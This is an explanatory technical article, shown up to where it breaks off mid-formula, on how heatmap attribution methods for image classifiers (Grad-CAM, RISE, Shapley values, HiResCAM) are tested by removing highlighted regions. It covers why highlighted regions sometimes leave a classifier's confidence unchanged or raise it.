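# Explanation methods that highlight regions with no effect on a classifier's decision, or that raise its confidence when removed

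## Heatmap explanations and how they are tested by removing parts of the input

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. For an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, software usually displays these scores as colours over the picture, producing a heatmap, or saliency map. People use heatmaps to check what a model based its decision on. *Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) gives the example of a biopsy image that a model labels malignant, either because of the shape of the cells or because of a smudge on the slide.

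One way to test a heatmap is to cover the region it highlights and run the classifier again. If the region drove the decision, the classifier's confidence in that class should fall. It often does, but sometimes it stays the same or even rises.

*MACE* (2020) presents a method that splits what an image classifier has learned into visual concepts and maps where each concept appears in a picture. When the researchers masked the area marked for the concept "ear", the class probabilities barely changed. They concluded that the network had compensated through the other concepts, but the result is also consistent with a classifier that never needed the ear. The same ambiguity arises with ordinary heatmaps, although a concept map is slightly different because it marks where something appears before anyone measures how much it matters.

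### What a classifier outputs and what a heatmap adds

For each class $c$, the last layer of a classifier computes a raw number called a logit, $z_c$, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and fox into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the class it predicted on the intact picture, which here is 0.844. This number may not match how often the classifier is right. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) point out in *endoExplain*, an audit of classifiers for colonoscopy images, that a classifier's score is not automatically a calibrated probability.

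A class's softmax probability can also change when its logit does not, because every softmax probability depends on every logit. If the cat logit in the example falls from 2 to 0 and nothing else changes, confidence in "dog" rises from 0.844 to 0.936 while the dog logit stays at 4. Any claim about importance must therefore specify the score, which is the number being explained, as either the logit or the softmax probability of a stated class.

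A heatmap breaks that score down by location. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a vector with one entry per input feature, which divides credit or blame for the prediction among the features. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, say that higher values in a map for one class should mark the regions that increase the model's score for that class.

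Not all heatmap formulas predict what happens when a highlighted region is removed, though most readers will interpret the heatmap that way. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. A removal test therefore checks a heatmap against the way people use it, which may require more than its formula guarantees.

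### How the main methods compute their scores

The input gradient measures how fast the score changes when a single pixel changes slightly. A network is not a linear function, but close to a given picture $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) explains:

$$z_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

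The vector $w$ has one entry per pixel value, and the heatmap usually shows the absolute value of each entry. This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributes to the score. Suppose the score is $3x_1 + x_2$, pixel 1 is black ($x_1 = 0$) and pixel 2 is white ($x_2 = 1$). The gradient is three times larger for pixel 1, yet painting pixel 1 black doesn't change the score because the pixel is already black.

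Grad-CAM works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the picture through banks of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the response of filter $k$ at grid cell $(i,j)$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class logit with respect to every cell, averages it over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive part:

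$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

With two feature maps weighted 0.5 and −0.25, a cell where the filters respond with 4 and 2 gets $0.5 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$. A cell with responses 1 and 4 gets −0.5, which the last step sets to zero, so the map does not show net evidence against the class.

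The grid is coarse. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, yields 7×7 values for a picture 224 pixels wide, so each value represents a square 32 pixels across. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the picture and rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, so the brightest spot is equally bright whether its original value was large or tiny. The averaging step can also highlight places that the model did not use, as Draelos and Carin showed.

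Occlusion does without gradients. It slides a patch across the picture, covers what lies beneath, and records the loss of confidence at each position. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), a work on face-recognition models, gives the formula as

$$S_{ij} = \phi(I, c) - \phi(I \odot B_{ij},\, c)$$

where $\phi(I,c)$ is the confidence in class $c$ for image $I$, and $B_{ij}$ is a mask equal to 0 inside the patch around $(i,j)$ and 1 elsewhere. The user has to pick the patch size, and Cooper and colleagues object that nobody knows the scale of the relevant features beforehand. Each value in an occlusion map is already the result of a small removal test. The map can still fail a larger one, since the effect of covering two patches together need not equal the sum of covering each alone.

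*RISE* (2018), short for randomized input sampling for explanation, replaces the sliding patch with thousands of random masks. Each mask $M_n$ dims some parts of the picture and leaves others visible. The classifier scores every masked copy, and the heatmap is the sum of the masks, each weighted by the score its copy received. Dividing by how often pixel $i$ was visible gives

$$S_c(i) = \frac{\sum_n s_c(x \odot M_n)\, M_n(i)}{\sum_n M_n(i)}$$

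which is roughly the average score of the copies that showed pixel $i$. Masks that happen to spare the important parts earn high scores, so those parts build up large totals. An irrelevant pixel ends up near the overall average score, not at zero. Cooper and colleagues report that the RISE researchers used 8,000 masks per picture for a ResNet-50, a larger relative of the ResNet-18, and that too few masks bias the map. Both RISE and occlusion need only the inputs and outputs of a model, so they work on any classifier.

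Transformers, the other main kind of network for images, cut the picture into patches and represent each one by a token, a list of numbers. In every layer, a token $i$ collects information from the others as a weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is the content taken from token $j$ and the attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. An extra classification token collects the information used for the final decision, so the simplest attention heatmap shows how much weight that token gives each patch in the last layer. By that layer, however, each token already contains information from other patches. Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing by combining the attention matrices of successive layers. In its simplest form, it multiplies the weights along each route from the classification token back to a patch, then adds up the routes. For example, if the classification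 token puts a weight of 0.5 on a token that put 0.4 on the patch in the layer before, that route contributes 0.2. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, call the approach empirically motivated and without theoretical justification. Neither kind of attention map depends on the class being explained, so a picture yields the same map for "dog" as for "cat".

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the $n$ parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. Part $i$ receives its average marginal gain over all sets it could join, in the form that Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out:

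$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Suppose a picture has two informative parts, an ear and a muzzle. The classifier's score is 0.1 with neither, 0.8 with either one alone, and 0.9 with both. The ear raises the score by 0.7 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.4. The muzzle also gets 0.4, and together they account for the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9. But covering the ear in the complete picture lowers the score by only 0.1.

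If calculated exactly, the Shapley formula gives zero to any part that never changes the score in any combination. An exact calculation requires one run of the model for every subset of parts, or about 560 trillion runs for a grid of 49 cells, so practical tools usually approximate. The values also depend on how an absent part is represented. Sarpong and Commey list several options: substitute one fixed reference value, average over many reference inputs, or average over inputs that agree with the parts still present. These can give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

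These families of methods are related. Cai shows that if a linear approximation replaces the network above the feature maps, the Shapley value of a grid cell equals its gradient times its activation, summed over the maps. Grad-CAM uses the averaged gradient instead.

### The removal test

A removal test replaces part of the input and measures the change in the score. In its basic form it runs as follows.

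1. Choose the score, for example the logit of the predicted class, and record its value $s(x)$ on the intact picture.
2. Compute the heatmap and rank the pixels or patches by it.
3. Take the highest-ranked region $R$, say the top 20% of pixels.
4. Replace $R$ with a fill, such as black, the mean colour, a blur or generated content, to get an altered picture $x_R$.
5. Run the classifier on $x_R$ and compute the drop, $\Delta = s(x) - s(x_R)$.
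6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with randomly chosen regions of equal size, and compare.

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco used this method on a classifier for polyps, growths on the wall of the bowel. They set the top 20% of pixels to the average colour of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and recorded the change in the polyp logit over 1,000 images. They took a positive drop, but not a zero or negative one, as a sign that the region supported the polyp class under that intervention. For each image they also made 20 random deletions of equal area. These lowered the logit too, so a drop supports a heatmap only to the extent that it exceeds the drop from random deletion. A filled patch can also shift the score by itself because it is unlike anything in the training images.

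The rule for choosing $R$ also matters. *Region-CAM* (2025) covers all places where the map exceeds 85% of its maximum, then measures accuracy and confidence again. It takes a slight change as a sign that the region may not matter much to the prediction. In this test, its method caused larger drops than Grad-CAM and two related methods. But the same threshold covers more of the image when a map has a broad bright plateau than when it has a narrow peak, so a method designed to highlight whole objects may benefit from that alone.

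### Deletion and insertion curves

The result of removing a single region depends on where its boundary is drawn. *RISE* avoids this problem with two measures that later work uses widely. The deletion curve plots the classifier's score as pixels are removed in order from most to least important. If the map ranks the pixels well, the score drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion curve starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise early and the area large.

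In an invented example, a classifier labels a picture "dog" with confidence 0.90. The picture is then removed in five steps of 20%. The table shows the confidence after each step for three orders of removal.

| Order of removal | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Heatmap B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
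| Random | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

The area is the sum over all steps of the average confidence at the step's two ends, multiplied by the step's width of 0.2. For heatmap A, this gives $0.2 \times (0.70 + 0.375 + 0.185 + 0.09 + 0.05) = 0.28$. Removing the brightest fifth of heatmap B has no effect, but its area is still better than the random order's because the rest of its ranking is decent. A heatmap can therefore have a fairly good area even if the region it highlights most has no effect.

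Part of the remedy is to examine the start of the curve separately. Poolpol and colleagues did this for a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Over the whole deletion curve, Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted attention rollout tied at 0.336, against 0.512 for random removal. Over the first 30% of removals, the rollout was slightly ahead, at 0.110 against 0.117, though the confidence intervals overlap. These figures come from a removal technique that blocks patches inside the attention computation. When the researchers painted patches black instead, Grad-CAM's lead over random removal almost disappeared, at 0.347 against 0.355.

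Areas from different papers are hard to compare for the same reason. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) replaces removed pixels with noise, while *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) replaces them with pixels from a blurred copy of the image. The sign-language paper reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM and 0.211 for random order, with insertion areas of 0.888 and 0.605 respectively. It presents Grad-CAM's advantage over random order as confirmation that the network relies on the highlighted region. This gap, averaged over 200 test images, is good evidence for the ranking as a whole, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the brightest patch in any one image.

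### Faithful maps and plausible maps

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it represents what the model does, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people expect to matter. Removal tests are meant to measure faithfulness. Other common tests reward plausibility, such as the pointing game, which checks whether the map's peak falls on the labelled object. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model may recognise a fridge partly from the microwave beside it, in which case a map loses points for correctly marking the microwave.

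In the polyp audit, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco took the 172 images on which the classifier's calibrated score was at least 0.90 and measured how often each method's heatmap peaked outside the polyp. Grad-CAM's did so in 50.6% of them. Eigen-CAM's had the lowest rate, 4.1%, even though the method maps the dominant pattern of activity in the network without using the class or the polyp score.

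The best evidence that heatmaps can look right and still fail a removal test comes from heart ultrasound. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. These networks output a quantity instead of a class, but the logic of the test still applies. One network, a video transformer, produced heatmaps that overlapped an expert's tracing of the ventricle 3.55 times as much as random maps did, which would probably have satisfied a cardiologist.

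Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle in every frame with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, and subtracted the change produced by replacing a control region of equal size. They did the same for the highlighted cells outside the tracing. In 62% of cases, neither replacement changed the estimate by as much as their threshold, yet the overlap in those cases was still 3.39 times chance. Higher overlap also barely helped identify the scans where the network depended on the ventricle, scoring 0.515 as a predictor, where 0.5 is chance. A second, convolutional network had an overlap of 4.20 times chance, only 18% higher than the first network's, but neither replacement reached the threshold in just 13% of its cases.

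The 62% probably includes some scans in which the network did not ignore both regions. Han and Kim replaced the regions in separate runs, so a scan would also be counted if the network could rely on either region when the other was replaced.

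## When a highlighted region counts as having no effect or the wrong effect

The drop that the removal test measures, or removal effect, defines both failures. For a region $R$ and a class $c$ it is

$$\Delta_c(R) = s_c(x) - s_c(x_R)$$

A highly scored region is a no-effect highlight if $|\Delta_c(R)| \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the tester fixes in advance. A region that the attribution method scored as supporting $c$ is a wrong-way highlight if $\Delta_c(R) < -\varepsilon$, meaning removing it raised the score for $c$ by more than the tolerance.

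The definition of a wrong-way highlight only fits methods whose scores show the direction of a region's effect. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, read a positive score as support for the target class and a negative one as support for the other classes, though several of the methods they compared never produce negative scores. One of these, Grad-CAM, keeps only net positive evidence, so a rise in the classifier's confidence after a highlighted region is removed contradicts its map. A heatmap of absolute input gradients discards the gradient's sign (*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, 2015). A bright pixel in such a map may raise or lower the class score, so a rise in confidence after its removal doesn't contradict the map.

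### What "no effect" can mean

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use toy models with four features, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if removed. Two of them are

$$f_2(x) = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

$$f_3(x) = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", so a bracket equals 1 if at least one of its features is present. In $f_2$ the feature $x_1$ has a weight of zero and cannot affect the output on any input. In $f_3$, removing $x_1$ from an input with all four features also changes nothing, because $x_2$ keeps the bracket at 1. But if $x_2$ had been missing from the start, removing $x_1$ would have cost 0.7.

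Removing $x_1$ alone changes neither $f_2$ nor $f_3$, but highlighting it is an error for $f_2$ and may be correct for $f_3$. No single removal from the full input changes $f_3$, so even the best possible ranking of its features starts with one whose removal alone has no effect. Proving that a feature never matters requires knowing how the model computes its output, because tests on more pictures only make the claim more likely.

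A region may also change the score, but by no more than a random region of equal size does. The random control measures this by subtracting the average effect of $m$ random regions $R_1, \dots, R_m$:

$$\Delta_c(R) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Delta_c(R_j)$$

The number of random regions limits the strength of the evidence from one image. The polyp audit by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco used 20 per image. Even if a highlighted region has a larger effect than all 20, a region chosen at random would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of doing the same.

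Results on text show how much a comparison with random scores can change the interpretation of a result. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, removes the words with the highest scores and records the fall in the probability of the predicted class. On its fact-checking dataset, attention weights produced an average fall of 0.037, barely more than the 0.034 produced by random scores. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's responses to altered copies of the input, reached 0.212. On a dataset of medical trial reports, attention scored −0.002 and random scores −0.001. Removing the words attention highlighted therefore raised the probability slightly, which is technically the wrong effect, but the change was close to that for random scores and too small to matter much.

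An explanation can do worse than random even when the words it highlights support the class. For example, removing the highlighted words might lower the score by 0.05, while removing random words lowers it by 0.08. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found explanations worse than random in nearly a third of the English configurations in which they deleted words, but that figure doesn't measure how often removing the highlighted words raised the score.

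*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found that a check that only records whether the classifier's score falls did not separate random maps from those of real attribution methods.

### Choices that can reverse the result

The same region of the same picture can pass or fail depending on how the tester sets up the comparison. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of attribution methods are highly sensitive to the fill used for removed pixels, but a region's result can change even when the fill stays the same.

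**Logit or probability.** Whether a highlight counts as no-effect or wrong-way can depend on which score is measured. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and fox are 12, 2 and 1, and removing a region lowers the dog logit to 9. The probability of "dog" falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9988. With a tolerance of 0.01 on the probability, the region is a no-effect highlight, although the logit fell by a quarter. The two scores can also move in opposite directions, because the softmax probability of a class depends on the other classes' logits too. In the earlier example, a removal that lowers the dog logit from 4 to 3.5 and the cat logit from 2 to 0 raises the probability of "dog" from 0.844 to 0.899. The region supports "dog" by its logit but is a wrong-way highlight by its probability. Researchers use both scores, sometimes in the same paper. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) computes deletion and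 insertion from the probability, and another faithfulness measure from the class logit.

Whether removing a region appears to raise or lower confidence can depend on which class is scored. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention and scores the class that the classifier predicted on the intact picture. A tester could instead use the correct label, or one fixed class for all pictures. With two classes, the choice can reverse the sign of the effect, because the probabilities sum to 1 and a fall of 0.2 in one is a rise of 0.2 in the other. Even with the right class, the score may be too broad a measure. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes a picture of two people in which the class score stayed high although little of the person in question remained visible. Its adapted deletion measure also takes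 the detected object's position into account.

**One region or several.** In $f_3$, removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone has no effect, but removing both costs 0.7. Edin and colleagues also consider a model with "and" in place of "or":

$$f_4(x) = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

Here removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.7, and removing $x_2$ afterwards lowers it no further. If $x_1$ is restored first, removing $x_2$ lowers the output by the full 0.7. A report that a highlighted region has no effect is therefore incomplete unless it states what else was missing from the input at the time.

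The classification depends on the tolerance, the size below which a change in confidence is treated as zero. With a tolerance of zero, almost any tiny rise counts as the wrong effect and almost nothing counts as having no effect. At the other extreme, some tests count only a change in the predicted class. The minimum-subset measure in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) plots the probability that the prediction flips as words are removed. With two classes, a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.55 doesn't count in such a test, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does. If the fill is random, the tester can set a more defensible tolerance by repeating the removal with new fills and treating any effect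 smaller than the variation between repeats as zero.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

*ERASER* gives the removal effect on the probability of the predicted class the name comprehensiveness, and pairs it with a test that keeps only the marked part:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p_c(x) - p_c(x_R)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p_c(x) - p_c(x_{\text{only }R})$$

A high comprehensiveness means that removing the marked region greatly lowers the model's confidence, and a negative value means that removing it raises the confidence. For sufficiency, a low value is better, since it means that the marked region alone nearly preserves the original confidence. In the earlier picture with an ear and a muzzle, the score is 0.9 with both and 0.8 with either alone, so the ear has a comprehensiveness of 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.1. Faithfulness criteria can therefore disagree, since the ear hardly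 matters by comprehensiveness but is almost enough to produce the decision by sufficiency.

Both measures need a cut-off that separates marked from unmarked parts. *ERASER* sets it to the average number of words that human annotators marked in each dataset. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, avoids a single cut-off by averaging the drop over $L$ steps of removal, starting with the most important parts:

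$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big[s_c(x) - s_c(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after step $k$. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, which introduced the measure for heatmaps, divides by $L+1$ because it counts the intact picture as a step. It replaced 100 squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, repeated this ten times, and compared the results with a random order over 5,040 pictures per dataset. The 100 squares cover only 15.7% of a picture, so the measure stays close to the region that a reader would notice on the heatmap. *ERASER* removes 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words instead.

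Removing more pixels adds steps that have little to do with the heatmap. Methods such as Grad-CAM set negative values to zero, and *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) reports that this left between 6% and 50% of pixels at exactly zero. Once all the pixels with positive values are removed, the rest are tied at zero, so the order of removing them is arbitrary.

Like a small deletion area, a positive AOPC can occur even when the first removal step had no effect or raised the score. A value near zero can come from removals that did nothing or from falls and rises that cancelled out. Averaging over many pictures hides more of this detail. *One Wave To Explain Them All* reports the median for its logit-based measure because some inputs give outlying values.

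Comparing AOPC between models is riskier than comparing methods on one model. Edin and colleagues calculated the exact contribution of every feature in $f_2$ and in another linear model, $f_1$, whose weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Both explanations are perfect, yet AOPC is 0.90 for $f_2$ and 0.75 for $f_1$, simply because $f_1$ spreads its reliance over more features. Real models differ in the same way. On one dataset, the highest AOPC that any ranking could achieve averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a value of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose to rescale each value between the lowest and highest that any order of removal can produce:

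$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Finding these limits exactly requires trying every order, which is feasible only for short texts. For longer texts, they use a search that keeps the few best partial orders at each step.

### Why "increase in confidence" can be good or bad

A widely used measure with a misleading name comes from *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which introduced a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient separately at each place. Its evaluation multiplies the picture by the heatmap, so bright regions stay visible and the rest goes dark. With $Y_i$ for the confidence on the full picture $i$ and $O_i$ for the confidence on the darkened one, the two main measures over $N$ pictures are

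$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

$$\text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The highlighted region is what remains, so a rise in confidence counts in the method's favour: the picture lost its distracting surroundings and kept the evidence. On ImageNet, confidence rose for 17.05% of pictures with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42% with Grad-CAM. These are not rates of wrong-way highlights.

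*Canonical Saliency Maps* uses the same names for the opposite test. It darkens the highlighted parts of a face and keeps the rest, because face-recognition models need to see the whole face and a heatmap that misses the face can leave the face almost untouched. Here a large average drop is good and an increase in confidence is bad. The increase rate is close to a rate of highlights with the wrong effect, but it counts any increase, however small.

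That tolerance matters in either version. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) added a sham method, Fake-CAM, to a comparison on the network VGG-16. Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15%, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM, and an increase rate of 45.51%, compared with 5.92%. A map that leaves nearly the whole picture visible hardly changes the confidence, and about half of these tiny changes are likely to be increases. A high increase rate therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a good explanation, or even a noticeable change in the classifier's output.

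Papers also use "deletion" for different tests. Unlike *RISE*, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least important pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better. A larger area is also better in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, but the reason is that its curve plots prediction flips instead of confidence.

### A negative average in deepfake detection

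Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, interpret a negative AOPC as evidence of misleading heatmaps. They studied networks that classify faces from videos as real or fake. One network learned from all the training data in one place. The others used federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of pictures. They simulated five organisations and used a parameter $\alpha$ to control how evenly the data was split among them. The shares were fairly similar at $\alpha = 1.0$ and very uneven at $\alpha = 0.1$.

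For each of 12,037 test pictures, they computed a Grad-CAM map for the class "fake". They then replaced the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the pixels with the picture's mean colour, and averaged the drop in the probability of "fake". They also measured the overlap between the brightest fifth of each federated model's map and the brightest fifth of the central model's map, as the shared area divided by the combined area.

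| Training | Accuracy | Mean AOPC | Standard deviation | Overlap with central model's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 97.31% | 0.069 | 0.308 | – |
| Federated, α = 1.0 | 96.68% | 0.166 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Federated, α = 0.5 | 95.31% | 0.108 | 0.301 | 0.547 |
| Federated, α = 0.3 | 94.43% | 0.049 | 0.283 | 0.534 |
| Federated, α = 0.1 | 78.42% | −0.010 | 0.056 | 0.132 |

Shahid and Mehboob conclude that the maps of the model with the most uneven data "actively point the wrong way". They base this on an average rise of about one percentage point, and their calculation does not rule out other explanations.

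They used the probability of "fake" on every picture, including the real ones. If a model gives a real face a "fake" probability of 0.02, masking can lower that probability by at most 0.02 but could raise it by up to 0.98. If masking raises it to 0.20, the model has become less confident in its decision, "real", but the calculated drop is −0.18. This is a wrong-way highlight for the class "fake", but it isn't evidence against the heatmaps of pictures the model flagged as fake, which are the ones a forensic reviewer would examine.

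The dataset has five fake videos for every real one, but Shahid and Mehboob do not report the ratio among the test pictures. If it is the same, an average of +0.010 on fake pictures and −0.112 on real ones would produce the reported mean and fit within the reported standard deviation. At that ratio, the small standard deviation also means that the average on fake pictures cannot be above about 0.014. The heatmaps for fake pictures might therefore not be misleading on average, but masking the regions they highlight would still have had very little effect.

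The final step of the test masks 100% of the picture, leaving one flat colour, so its result is the same whatever the heatmap looked like. This step alone could produce the reported mean of −0.0104, if the first nine steps had no effect on average and the flat picture received a "fake" probability 0.104 higher than the intact one. Shahid and Mehboob also report no random control, so masking random parts of the face might have raised the probability just as much.

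The central model also has failures, despite its positive mean AOPC. AOPC cannot exceed 1 here, so if no picture had a negative value, a mean of 0.0694 would allow a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.0694 \times 0.9306} = 0.254$. The reported standard deviation is 0.308, so some pictures must have negative values. Together, the mean and standard deviation imply that at least 1.5% of the pictures, or about 180, had a negative AOPC. The true number is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that each of them had the lowest possible value.

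The objection that Edin and colleagues raised applies to the comparison between models. Shahid and Mehboob say that the federated models with $\alpha$ of 0.3 or more match or exceed the central model in faithfulness, but in their own figures the model with $\alpha = 0.3$ scores below it. The higher means at 0.5 and 1.0 may only show that masking changes those models' outputs more. The small standard deviation at 0.1 suggests that masking hardly changed that model's output, in which case no heatmap could have had a high AOPC.

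Two unrelated maps that each mark a random fifth of the picture would overlap by 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11 on average, so the 0.132 overlap for the model at $\alpha = 0.1$ is close to chance. That model's maps differ almost completely from the central model's. But two models that use different evidence should have different maps, so the overlap cannot show whether either set is faithful.

A clearer test would use only fake pictures that the model correctly flagged, mask 10% or 20% of each, and count how often the probability rises by more than a stated tolerance, with random masks for comparison. *What Pixels Are Enough?* already restricts its test to correctly classified pictures and stops at 90% removal.

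## Methods that highlight regions the classifier does not use

A region whose removal changes nothing may still hold evidence that the classifier would have used if something else had been missing, like $x_1$ in the model $f_3$, so highlighting it can be justified. But if no change to the region, alone or together with other changes, can alter the output, any highlight there is an error of the attribution method. Researchers can sometimes establish from the network's weights that a region has no influence, and they have also built networks in which they cut the connection themselves. The choice of fill doesn't affect this conclusion, because replacing the region with black, a blur or another photograph would leave the output unchanged.

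### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, so every cell of a map gets the same weight. The classifier itself may treat the cells very differently. Take a network whose last convolutional layer produces one feature map with two cells, and whose final layer multiplies the first cell by 2 and the second by 0. If a picture produces activations of 1 and 4, the logit is

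$$z = 2 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 = 2$$

Suppose a feature map has two cells with activations (1, 4), and the logit is twice the first activation. The logit is then 2 whatever the second cell holds. The gradient with respect to the two cells is (2, 0), which averages to 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by this average and gets (1, 4), so its map is brightest at the cell that has no effect on the logit. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives (2, 0), which is what each cell adds to the logit.

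Averaging can also hide a negative weight. With final weights of 3 and −1, the average is again 1 and the map is again (1, 4), but the second cell now lowers the logit by 4. Setting that cell, the brightest in the map, to zero raises the logit from −1 to 3.

Draelos and Carin proposed the cell-by-cell version under the name HiResCAM:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

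If a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradient equals the fully connected layer's weights, and the values in a HiResCAM map add up to the class logit apart from a constant. The proof that the positive part of the map marks only locations that raise the logit relies on this result. It doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers. It also applies to cells of the feature map, each of which draws on a patch of the image wider than the square it covers on the heatmap.

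The averaging problem does not arise at the last convolutional layer of many common networks. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet reduce each feature map to its average before the final layer, so all cells of a map have the same weight, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce identical maps. The problem affects networks such as VGG-16, which feed each cell separately into the layers above, and it can affect Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers of any network.

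To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin removed the averaging step from a ResNet and a DenseNet and trained both networks on photographs of 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cell-by-cell contributions for every class. HiResCAM's error was zero only because the contributions used as the reference were calculated with HiResCAM.

They also showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet to paid online workers. For dogs, 71% of answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight as bigger, and 14% rated HiResCAM's as bigger. Grad-CAM's highlight was also rated more focused on the dog, by 53% to 26%. Most other classes gave similar results, so the less faithful method often looked more plausible. In chest scans, the same error could mislead a doctor. In examples of two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had relied on the heart and the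 body wall.

### A network with no connection to the bottom of the picture

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied what Grad-CAM does when part of the picture cannot reach the output at all. They began with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU step that sets negative responses to zero, a max-pooling step that keeps the largest response in each small square, and one linear layer that computes the logit. They set every weight attached to the lower half of the feature maps to zero, and drew the remaining weights and the filters at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any cell $(i,j)$ satisfies

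$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m_{ij}\rVert_2$$

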